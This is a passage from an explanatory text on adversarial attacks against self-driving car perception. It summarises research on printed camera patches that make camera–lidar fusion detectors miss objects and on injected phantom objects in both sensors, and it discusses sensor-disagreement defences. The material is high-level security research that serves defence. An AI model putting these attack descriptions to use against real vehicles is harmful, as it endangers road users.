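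Camera attacks can also affect systems with lidar. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes printed patches that make camera–lidar detectors miss objects, even though they alter only the camera image. The attack targets programs that merge raw data or learned features from both sensors before detecting objects. A program that kept a separate lidar detection could still detect the obstacle, provided it didn't discard detections the camera didn't confirm.

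Requiring the camera and lidar to agree is a weak check if an attacker can influence both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) placed a false object in the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points at the same position, which deceived a recent perception model in 85.5% of cases on 400 KITTI scenes. The experiment inserted the image patches and points directly into the data, so it doesn't show that an attacker could align an infrared projector and a lidar transmitter on a moving car.

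Even a reliably detected disagreement between sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. The method from Zhang and Zhang's group can identify up to n − 2 attacked sensors in a system with one lidar and n cameras. With only two cameras, it can detect an attack but cannot identify its source. A car that cannot identify the source could brake for the shortest distance any sensor reports. This would protect it from a camera that places a lorry too far away, but a false lidar obstacle could stop it on an empty road.
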